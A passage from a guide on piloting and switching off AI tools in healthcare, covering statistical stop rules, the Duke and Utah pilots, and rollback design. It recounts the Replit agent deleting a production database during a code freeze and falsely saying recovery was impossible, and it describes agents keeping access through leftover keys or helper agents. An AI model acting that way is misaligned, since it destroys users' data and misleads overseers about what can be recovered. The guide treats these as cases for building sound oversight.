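The hospital can partly avoid the problem by collecting most of its cases in shadow running, where mistakes reach nobody, and using that evidence to decide how many patients to expose next. After 1,000 shadow letters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a pilot of 1,600 letters could contain about five failures. If the hospital could accept only one, it should first collect 4,800 shadow letters without a failure, because 1,600 × 3/4,800 = 1. This calculation covers only the tool's own errors. Readers may also become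 careless once they see the flags, which is a reason to keep the first assistive pilot small even after a long and successful shadow run.

### Showing that the work has not got worse

For many measures, the right standard is the performance of the existing process rather than an error-free run, because the existing process makes errors too. In the shadow run, the readers alone caught 70 of 80 urgent letters. The hospital needs to know whether readers with flags do at least about as well.

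No sample can prove that two rates are exactly equal. In a *non-inferiority* test, the organisation sets a *margin*, the largest loss it would accept, and checks whether the data rule out a larger one. The Swedish mammography trial used a margin of 20% more interval cancers.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove safety, though it is often treated as proof. Suppose the computer shows flags on a randomly chosen half of the letters, and readers catch 35 of 40 urgent letters in each half. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. At 20 urgent letters a week, the data are compatible with the flags causing nearly three more missed patients every week.

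The usual approximation for the number of urgent letters needed in each group is:

*Letters per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × r × (1 − r) ÷ margin²*

Here r is the share of urgent letters that readers catch, which is 0.875 at this desk. The 1.96 sets the risk of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin at 2.5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of passing a tool that makes no difference at 80%. With a margin of five percentage points, the hospital needs 686 urgent letters in each group, or 69 weeks of the whole desk's work. With a margin of ten points, it needs 172 urgent letters in each group, or 17 weeks.

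Choosing ten points could give results this year, but it means accepting that the desk might miss two more urgent patients a week. The clinicians who know what happens to such patients should decide whether that is tolerable. If they say no, the desk may be unable to run a large enough trial on its own, and may need to keep the readers' full check or join with other hospitals.

The losses that the margin allows can also add up over successive versions. If each new version only has to be within five points of the previous one, four updates could lower performance by 20 points without any of them failing the test. Each comparison should use the same baseline, such as the readers' results before they had the tool.

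### Looking at the results more than once

Managers want to see results every week, but each check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for a real effect. If the tool makes no difference, and an evaluator tests at the usual 5% level and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned looks, so that with five looks each is tested at the 1% level. This is slightly stricter than necessary. The *O'Brien–Fleming* method, common in drug trials, requires very strong evidence at the early looks and keeps nearly the whole 5% for the last one. It suits a decision to advance, which is rarely urgent. For a decision to stop because of harm, an organisation may reasonably accept more false alarms, since a needless pause usually does less damage than a late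 one.

Repeated looks can also invalidate the rule of three. A team might decide to advance after 1,000 clean letters in a row, starting again from zero after each failure. Any tool will eventually pass this test. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.3%, the rate the test is supposed to rule out, would get its 1,000 clean letters after about 6,400 letters on average, or less than seven weeks of the whole desk's work. The team should therefore keep every failure in the total, and start a new count only when the tool has changed enough that the old results no longer describe it. It should also limit the number of new starts and report all of them.

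### Stop rules by severity

At this desk, a rule that ends the pilot at the first missed urgent letter would almost certainly be triggered even if the tool had no effect. Readers without flags miss one urgent letter in eight, so they would probably miss about four of the pilot's 32 urgent letters, and the chance of missing at least one is nearly 99%. The rules therefore have to separate events that should never happen from events that already happen at a known rate.

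| Kind of event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Should never happen | The tool changes a booking or contacts a patient | Switch it off after one event and investigate before any restart |
| Serious, but also happens without the tool | A reader with flags marks an urgent letter routine | Move the patient up the queue at once; pause the pilot at the eighth case |
| A safeguard is failing | Readers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in four weeks, or more than 5% of a day's letters get no score | Hide the flags until someone has found and fixed the cause |
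| Minor | A flag arrives a few minutes late | Record it and review it weekly |

The threshold is eight because, if the flags change nothing, the chance of eight or more misses among 32 urgent letters is about 4%, so the rule will rarely stop a harmless pilot. The count can only go up, so the hospital can check it every day without increasing that 4%. But if the flags doubled the miss rate to one in four, the rule would stop the pilot only 57% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms, and there are too few urgent letters for any threshold to catch real problems reliably and still cause few false alarms. The desk therefore also needs rules about planted errors and unscored letters, which can be triggered within days.

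The document should set out what has to happen before a paused pilot can resume. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's use of a model built for long tasks, and it later restored access. An organisation can likewise treat a pause as temporary, with conditions for ending it. For the referral desk, these might be a known cause, a repaired version that passes repeated tests on the case that failed, and a decision by someone outside the project team. Without such conditions, the flags will probably come back once enough people complain about their absence.

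### Gates at Duke

Duke University's health system has a fairly complete set of gates. According to Sandhu and colleagues, its innovation institute and clinical experts choose the outcome measures before anyone builds a model, and set targets relative to current practice. They test the model on old records for accuracy, workload (such as the number of alerts per shift) and cost (such as the cost of each false positive). Where possible, they also test it on more recent patients and on patients from Duke's community hospitals. A model that passes goes into silent mode, while a few clinical leaders see delayed results and check whether the thresholds make sense. For its sepsis warning system, Duke also set up an external board, including clinical researchers, to oversee safety and effectiveness.

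A separate programme, ABCDS Oversight, reviews clinical algorithms across the health system. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes its four phases, which include model development and silent evaluation. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares the checkpoints between phases to regulatory stop points, and says the programme covered 52 models when Duke published the framework. A checkpoint form from Duke (2024) is used to record a recommendation on whether to proceed and the reasons for it, with conclusions on clinical value and safety, usability, fairness and regulatory standing.

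Duke leaves the decision to a committee. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes after approval, instead proposes fixed thresholds that lead to one of four decisions: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. The thresholds include a floor that no version may fall below and a fixed reference for comparison. In the paper's test on a sepsis model, one version went to clinical review because it performed worse than the reference. At the referral desk, the floor might be a sensitivity of 80% and the reference the 90% measured in the shadow run. A new version at 85% would be above the floor but below the reference, so clinicians would have to review it before it advanced.

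Thresholds are harder to dismiss after a disappointing result, while a committee can respond to a problem nobody predicted. A hospital can use both if the committee can hold back a tool that met the thresholds but cannot advance one that missed them.

A gate also needs a rule for unclear results, which will be the most common kind in a small pilot. Without one, a pilot with inconclusive results tends to carry on because nobody has a reason to end it. It is safer to hold the pilot at its current size for one more period, then end it unless the new evidence meets the criteria.

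### Starting with a small share of the work

Organisations with very large volumes often advance by raising the percentage of traffic that a new system handles. Gupta and colleagues write that the bank Nubank gives each new version of its customer-support agents 1–5% of the traffic and watches four measures: the share of customers who solve their problem without a person, customer satisfaction, transfers to human staff, and errors. In its card-delivery tests, Nubank first ruled out some candidates that scored poorly offline, then started each remaining variant at 1%.

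The bank needs several measures because one can improve at the expense of another. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to human staff, but it then does less of the work.

One per cent is a convenient starting point for a company with millions of conversations. At a million a month, 1% gives 10,000 cases, which is enough to support a failure rate below 0.03% if none of them fails. At the referral desk, 1% is ten letters a week and one urgent letter every five weeks, so a small office does better to start with one or two clinics. A large company should limit the absolute number of cases as well as the percentage, because 1% of a million is still 10,000 people.

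### Changes that restart the count

Thirty thousand cases without errors are weak evidence if they come from six different versions of the tool. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, gives a useful test of whether a change matters in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to US federal agencies usually known as M-25-21. It defines a *significant modification* as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. So a change in who uses the tool, or what they use it for, can count even if the software stays the same.

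Duke's form is for documenting changes to a model's inputs, interface and recommended threshold, and to the decisions it supports. Zhou adds that in regulated fields, a significant change in a product's behaviour may call for a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator. The rules for the referral desk might be as follows.

| Change | Evidence about the tool | Evidence about staff using it |
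|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Start again with replay | Start again |
| Reworded instructions or new reference documents | Rerun all tests, then start a new count | Start again if the outputs look different |
| New threshold | Recalculate from stored scores | Start again, because readers see a different set of flags |
| New screen layout | Keep | Start again |
| New clinic | Keep for the old clinics, start a count for the new one | Same |
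| New server | Keep, if the same letters get the same scores | Keep |

A newer model can be better overall and still fail at something the old one did reliably. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customers' data before replying unless the instructions explicitly told it to. GPT-4.1 had inferred from context that it should. One added instruction fixed the problem, and the new version then did better with customers, although its answers were longer. The bank runs its full set of tests before any change of model, and this example shows why that is necessary even when the new model has a good general reputation.

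Frequent updates make some standards impossible to verify. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, the desk will process at most 8,000 letters with any one version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,700. The hospital can ask for a contract that keeps a version available for the length of the pilot. If it can't get one, it should run each new version in shadow beside the old one on the same letters and examine every case where they differ. This quickly shows whether the new version behaves differently, though letters processed with the old version still can't be counted towards the new version's total.

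### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic is piloting an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. The company told Fortune (2026) that the pilot covers 190 common medicines.

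Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and then a third phase begins. Doctronic's founders gave Fortune a different account, in which a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals *in each category of medicine* and the company then checks a random 10%. If there were 20 categories, for example, the founders' version would require 5,000 advance reviews.

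By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would support an error rate below 1.2%, and all 1,250 without an error would support a rate below 0.24%. The 10% sample is a much weaker check. If the system makes five wrong renewals in a month, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of them. Sampling can reveal a persistent problem over several months, but it will miss most of the patients affected.

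After about three months, the pilot still required a licensed practitioner to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Hired testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the plan leaves most of those measurements to later phases.

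TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information such as a laboratory result |
| AI passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, thought this overcautious |

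The physicians therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of cases. Doctronic had told Fortune that its system matched clinicians 99.2% of the time. The two figures may define agreement differently, but the gap is a good reason to measure agreement again locally. The important number for the decision to advance is 65, because without advance review, about one in eleven of the system's renewals would go out although a physician would have wanted to know more first. Some of those patients would be fine, and the disagreements the state had seen by the three-month update carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on what the parties' agreement counts as an error, which they should have settled before the results came in. The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it had failed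 to ask about.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that it had not been consulted and that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, checking for problems such as side effects and new drug interactions. It asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to later phases, when patients could get refills before a clinician reviews the case.

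*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. The state has since approved three more health pilots and brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). One of the companies, Nolla Health, prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then spot-checks at least 10% each month. A hundred cases without an error support only the conclusion that the error rate is below 3%, which is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness than for a heart medicine. Nolla met the medical board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

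The other two companies are August AI, which refills prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar reduction in review for August AI, from checks before each refill to checks afterwards. HealthDay says both companies need written approval from the regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is better than advancing automatically after a set number of patients, because a pilot can reach that number even if reviewers find problems.

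### What the law requires of a pilot

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight. They also have to offer timely human review and appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

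A pilot is exempt from these practices on four conditions:

- it is limited in scale and duration;
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- where possible, the people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

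The memorandum gives no maximum number of cases or weeks, so each agency decides for itself what "limited" means.

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, such as systems that select job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. In many cases, the provider may assume approval if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. It must also register the test. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

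Article 61 requires informed consent. People must learn the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience, and their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. Law enforcement is exempt where asking for consent would prevent the test. Article 60 also requires that the provider can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. This is hard for a referral desk to meet, because correcting a wrong mark takes seconds but doesn't undo the three weeks a patient has already waited.

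These limits affect what a test can prove. The desk would receive 26,000 letters in six months. Even if every patient took part and nothing went wrong, that would be slightly too few to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Some patients will refuse, and if they are older or sicker than the rest, the results will not describe them well.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment moves the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal would also have extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which have their own rules on clinical investigations. A referral tool may well count as a medical device, so a European hospital should check the amended article and those rules before it sets its dates.

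### Whether a pilot can become a way round the safeguards

Critics worry that an organisation could call a system a pilot for as long as that is convenient, and M-25-21 partly supports their concern. An agency that wants to waive a minimum practice for a deployed system has to assess the risk in writing, renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. To exempt a pilot, it needs only the chief AI officer's certification. The memorandum also gives that officer the job of promoting the agency's AI goals, so the officer who grants the exemption has a reason to want the project to go ahead.

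Agencies also report less publicly about pilots than about deployed systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list their pilots, but they have to answer the questions about risk only for fully deployed high-impact systems. Those questions include whether the system has been independently reviewed and whether people can appeal. Someone whose claim goes through a pilot could find the project in the inventory but learn nothing about its safeguards.

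A pilot can also gradually turn into something larger. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep" in Utah. She says that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without the scrutiny the first version received. She also found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

The case for exempting pilots is that some safeguards depend on evidence that only a pilot can supply. An agency cannot realistically describe a tool's benefits, or how staff respond to it, before anyone has used it. If a 200-case trial needed the same paperwork as a national service, agencies might skip it and rely on the vendor's figures, or never test tools that could help people. M-25-21 also keeps the minimum practices in force where practicable. Utah can immediately remove a company that breaks the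 law or its agreement, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*.

The argument for exempting pilots is good for some of the practices and weak for others. An agency may need pilot results to complete its impact assessment, but it can train staff, monitor errors, give people a way to reach a human reviewer and provide an off switch without them. People in a pilot need these protections at least as much as later users do, because less is known about the system. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only the requirements that depend on the pilot's results, ended on a fixed date, and required the agency to publish its findings. The date matters most, because a team whose exemption ends in six months has to collect the evidence by then or switch the system off.

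## Stopping the system and undoing what it did

A hospital must be able to switch the tool off on any day, even with hundreds of letters in the system and nobody sure what the tool has done to them. This is harder than switching it off on the last day of a pilot, when everyone expects it.

Suppose the referral desk has moved to a later pilot, in which the tool marks letters urgent or routine, books appointments and writes to family doctors. An update makes it lose the second page of some faxes, and it marks several urgent letters routine. The hospital has to notice the problem, cut off the tool's access, find every affected patient and correct each case. These steps are independent of the model if a person or a simple program can do all four while the model is wrong, unresponsive or unreachable.

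A model becoming unreachable is the easiest failure to plan for, because people soon notice it. A model that makes mistakes while still running is more dangerous. It may keep answering questions about its own work, and those answers can be as wrong as the work.

| Task | Depends on the model | Independent of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The tool writes a daily report on its own errors | A separate program counts unscored letters, and staff reread a random sample |
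| Cut off access | Someone types an instruction telling the agent to stop | The booking system refuses every request from the tool's login |
| Find the affected cases | The agent lists the patients whose records it changed | The booking system's log lists every change made under that login |
| Restore them | The agent reverses its own steps | Staff restore saved values with a program that does not call the model |

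Agents are not very good at reversing their own steps. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested basic recovery strategies on agents that operate a computer, and even the most capable models did not recover completely.

### Cutting off access

The switch has to be in software that the tool has no permission to change. At the desk, the booking system could check a setting before each change the tool requests, and refuse the change if the setting is "off". It should also refuse if it cannot read the setting, so that a network fault does not leave the tool free to act. A stop button in the supplier's control panel is less reliable, because it works only while the supplier's service does.

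The hospital should then revoke the tool's passwords and access keys. Closing its account may not be enough, because many systems issue temporary keys that work until they expire. An agent might keep making bookings for an hour after its account is closed. Some agents also start helper agents with their own keys. The tool needs a separate login from the start. If it uses a reader's login, the hospital cannot shut it out without also shutting out the reader, and nobody can tell later which of them made a change.

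The team can check all this by switching the tool off while it is working on fictional patients and counting the changes it makes afterwards. If three more bookings appear ten minutes later, the tool has a route that nobody had listed.

### Work already under way

Cutting off the tool does not stop work it has already handed over. For example, 40 letters to family doctors may be waiting in the mail server, and reminder messages may be scheduled for next week. The hospital needs a list of these queues and a way to freeze each one. It also has to look for half-finished jobs. If an agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking a new one, stopping the agent between the two steps leaves the patient with no appointment.

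A lost confirmation is the most awkward case. The booking system makes the booking, but its reply never arrives, so neither the agent nor the person clearing up knows whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem in 2,880 pairs of trials, using simulated business tasks such as renewing a subscription. The agents succeeded in 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the researchers dropped the confirmation, the agents recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply trying again created a duplicate, such as a second payment, in 53% of trials.

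The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique code attached to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks whose services supported these keys, the agents recovered every time and made no duplicates. Most of the other services ignored the keys, so the recovery rate across all tasks rose only from 43% to 53%, which could be chance. The main study used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues saw the same gap between normal success and recovery in larger commercial ones. A hospital should therefore check whether its booking system recognises repeated requests, because a better model cannot add that ability to the system.

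Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can create the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which a restored agent could repeat actions in outside systems unless there was a record of which ones had already taken effect. Before the desk restarts anything, a person should compare each unfinished job with the booking system.

### Logs and backups outside the model's reach

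The hospital needs a log to find the affected patients. The booking and mail systems should write it to storage that the tool's login can't edit. A complete record of an agent's reasoning is useful for diagnosing a failure but too long to read in an emergency. Huo and colleagues note that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. The hospital therefore also needs a short list of changes, with the case, old value, new value, time and tool version for each.

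A good list can save a lot of work. If the faulty update ran for three weeks, the tool left about 2,650 letters unflagged, and rereading them all would take 221 hours. If the log also shows that only 150 of them were multi-page faxes, staff can reread those in under 13 hours.

Backups need the same protection. The tool's login should not be able to delete or overwrite them, and they should be stored in a different account from the live data. Staff also need to know that the backups exist, as a well-known incident with a coding agent showed.

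In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with an AI agent from Replit. According to The Stack, he posted on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. In another post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had told him that it had destroyed all versions of his database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. He then found that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he ran the rollback himself.

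Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database. According to NDTV, he said that users could restore Replit's backups with one click. The company also began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This separation is a better safeguard than a code freeze imposed only through the agent's instructions.

It is unclear whether the agent invented its answer or lacked the information, but either way, a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. A hospital should keep its recovery instructions on paper or in a system the model does not control. Staff should try the restore before believing any message that it is impossible.

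### Restoring an earlier version

Going back to the previous version after an update causes trouble can make matters worse if only part of the system goes back. This happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, in a case that did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

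Knight had eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. In late July it installed new code on seven of them, but a technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders with this setting activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally checked whether an order was complete and then stopped, but a change in 2005 had disconnected that check, so the server kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

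While this was going on, Knight's staff tried to find the fault in the live system. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But incoming orders still had the new setting, so these servers began to run Power Peg as well.

The old code had been safe only as long as no order activated it. Something similar could happen at the referral desk. Suppose version 2.4 of the tool gives higher scores than version 2.3, so the hospital raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. If the hospital later restores version 2.3 but leaves the threshold at 0.8, the tool will no longer flag urgent letters that score between 0.6 and 0.8.

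The hospital should therefore save the model version, instructions, threshold, reference documents and data format as one set, and restore them together. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends giving each such set a single identifying tag. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, these belong in the set too. Otherwise, a false note such as "letters from this clinic are never urgent" would survive the return to the old model. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a new version of an agent's whole memory each time the agent adds to it, so that a user can go back to any of them. (All of this assumes that the supplier still offers the old model.)

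The hospital should not restore all patient data from a backup. Restoring last Monday's database on Friday would erase four days of correct work by its own staff. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports small tests of this problem. An agent changed a file, a second person edited the same file, and a program then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This erased the second person's work in all eight tests. A more careful program, designed to remove only the agent's change, preserved the other edit when the two were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

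In a similar test with a database, undoing the agent's change also deleted a record that someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed. Staff at the desk should reverse the tool's changes one by one, and only where the current value is still the one the tool entered.

### Which actions can be undone

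How easily staff can undo an action should determine whether the tool may take it alone. The referral desk could use four classes.

| Class | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Flagging a letter that nobody has acted on yet | The tool may act alone, if other software saves the old value |
| Reversible for a limited time | Cancelling an appointment, while the slot is still free | The system holds the slot until a person has checked the cancellation |
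| Open only to compensation | Sending a family doctor the wrong advice | A person approves each letter before it goes out |
| Irreversible | Sending a patient's diagnosis to a stranger | The tool has no means of doing it, and a person who has read the file decides |

Waghmare and Sufi propose a similar scale with five levels, from actions with no effect to irreversible ones. An agent may take actions at the two lowest levels by itself, but must never take irreversible actions on its own. They set three conditions for true restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is restoring it must have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message from the hospital's system, for example, fails the last condition if the recipient has already read it.

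The classes are harder to apply than they look. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 agent tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with help from an AI model. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the rest were stricter. The right label can also depend on the software in which the action takes place. In tests with a simple form, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When staff disagree about a label, the desk should use the stricter one until someone has tested the undo in the desk's own systems.

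### One letter wrongly marked routine

Suppose the tool reads only the first page of a two-page fax on 1 June and marks the patient as routine. The hospital's remaining options depend mostly on when someone notices the mistake.

A *database transaction* helps only in the first moments. It groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. These might be the mark, the patient's place in the routine queue and a note in the file. If the system crashes halfway through, the database discards them all, and the letter returns to the readers. Once the transaction is complete, or *committed*, the database can no longer cancel it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent's database tool committed each change before reporting back, so a later command to cancel it had no effect. Reversing the change then required a saved copy of the old value.

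*Delayed execution* gives people more time by holding the tool's decision until after a check or a fixed delay. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing messages in an outbox until software has checked the whole task. At the desk, routine marks could wait until the end of the next working day, after a reader has looked at a sample and a program has compared page counts. Urgent marks should take effect at once, because a needless early appointment does less harm than a day's delay for someone who is seriously ill.

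After that, the hospital needs *compensating actions*, which offset what it can't erase. The idea comes from a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, which *POLAR* (2026) cites as the origin of recent work on agents. They called a long series of transactions a *saga*. Each step in a saga has a matching action that offsets it, and if a later step fails, the system carries out these actions in reverse order.

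Suppose a reader finds the mistake on 22 June and changes the mark to "urgent". The record is then correct, but the patient has already waited three weeks. A clinician should telephone the patient, ask whether the symptoms have changed and arrange the earliest possible appointment. The family doctor, who may have told the patient not to worry, needs a corrected letter. The specialist needs to know about the delay because it may affect which tests to do first. Staff should also check which date the system uses to order the urgent queue. If it uses the date of the correction, the patient will go to the back of the queue.

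None of this gives back the three weeks, and if the illness became untreatable in that time, no compensation is adequate. A routine mark is therefore reversible only at first. The easiest protection is to find mistakes early, so the hospital should base its holding period and sampling on how long an urgent patient can safely wait.

### Research on undo for agents

Researchers have begun to build these methods into the software that runs AI agents. Most of the results come from preprints and laboratory tests.

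*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of the agent's own computer with compensating actions for outside services. All the agent's requests to those services pass through a separate program, which saves the affected database rows before each change. To undo the changes, the program restores the saved rows in reverse order. It blocks any request for which it has no compensating action. The method added only 1–3% to task time. A user can start the rollback without asking the agent, so the method does fairly well on the independence test.

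But the prototype can undo outside changes only in databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which would not be true in a hospital booking system. *POLAR* says that in a system called SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions. Systems like this do less well on the independence test, because the model that misread the task also plans the repair.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether software can undo them. In the paper's example of an agent booking a holiday, the system lets the agent reserve a flight and a hotel straight away, because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the confirmation email until every booking has succeeded. In a test, the system stopped all 500 emails that should not go out and sent all 500 that should. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of bad emails might still get through.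 The protection also depends on someone correctly labelling the action as irreversible.

Mohammadi and colleagues also gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing while an agent worked on simulated retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. With most other methods, it completed at most two. However, it completed 16 with the simpler method of restoring a saved state and replaying the steps, so this test gives little reason to prefer Atomix over that method.

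Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in coding agents and similar systems.

| Feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved state | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Reading the log to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
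| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

Of the 128 attempts, 54 recovered something and 45 failed. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. In Kilo Code, an undo reversed the main agent's changes but not those of its helper agents. These numbers are not failure rates, because most of the reports were complaints on GitHub, and people rarely report an undo that works. Comparing features is somewhat more informative. None of the 25 reports about logs described a complete failure, perhaps because a log lets a person work out a repair the designers hadn't planned for.

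None of the 38 systems in everyday use could offset an agent's completed actions in outside services. Hapuarachchi found three research systems that had tested this, but no public report of anyone using them in real work. Rollback is also rare in research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found some form of it in 27. An organisation that buys an agent should therefore expect to build most of the undo mechanism itself, or to restrict the agent to actions that the organisation's existing systems can reverse.

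### Automatic and human triggers

Some stops have to be automatic because people are too slow. Knight lost about $10 million a minute while its servers kept trading. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The SEC found that the monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and was not connected to the servers sending the orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies of one trading group.

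An automatic trigger will also stop the tool when nothing is wrong. The referral tool flags about 23 of the 200 letters that arrive each day. If a program stops it whenever the count falls below 15 or rises above 32, chance alone will cause about one false stop a month. With limits of 10 and 36, chance will cause less than one a year. In practice there would be more false stops, because patients are sicker on some days than others. If a fault halved the number of flags, the narrow limits would catch it on the first day about four times in five, and the wide limits about one time in four. A false stop causes the desk little trouble, so it can use the narrow limits.

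If the tool flagged 23 letters but chose the wrong ones, neither pair of limits would catch the error. A reader might, because people can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But readers are slower, and they may hesitate to interrupt their colleagues' work even though the pilot's rules let any of them stop the tool. The desk needs both the limits and the readers, and either should be able to trigger a stop without waiting for the other.

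The trigger can crash, so it also needs monitoring. It can send a signal every ten minutes, and the booking system can refuse the tool's requests if the signal does not arrive. Once a week, a member of staff can feed the trigger a false count and check that the tool stops. The first such check would have shown that the switch in Wu's monitoring tool was not connected to anything.

Automating the stop is safer than automating the restoration. The AWS guidance recommends returning automatically to the previous version when quality falls below a threshold, and aims to do so within minutes. This is reasonable if the previous version was running yesterday with the same data and settings. If anything around it has changed, Knight's experience is a reason not to restore it automatically. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the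 market. Staff should first cut off the tool's access, then find the cause, and only then decide what to restore.

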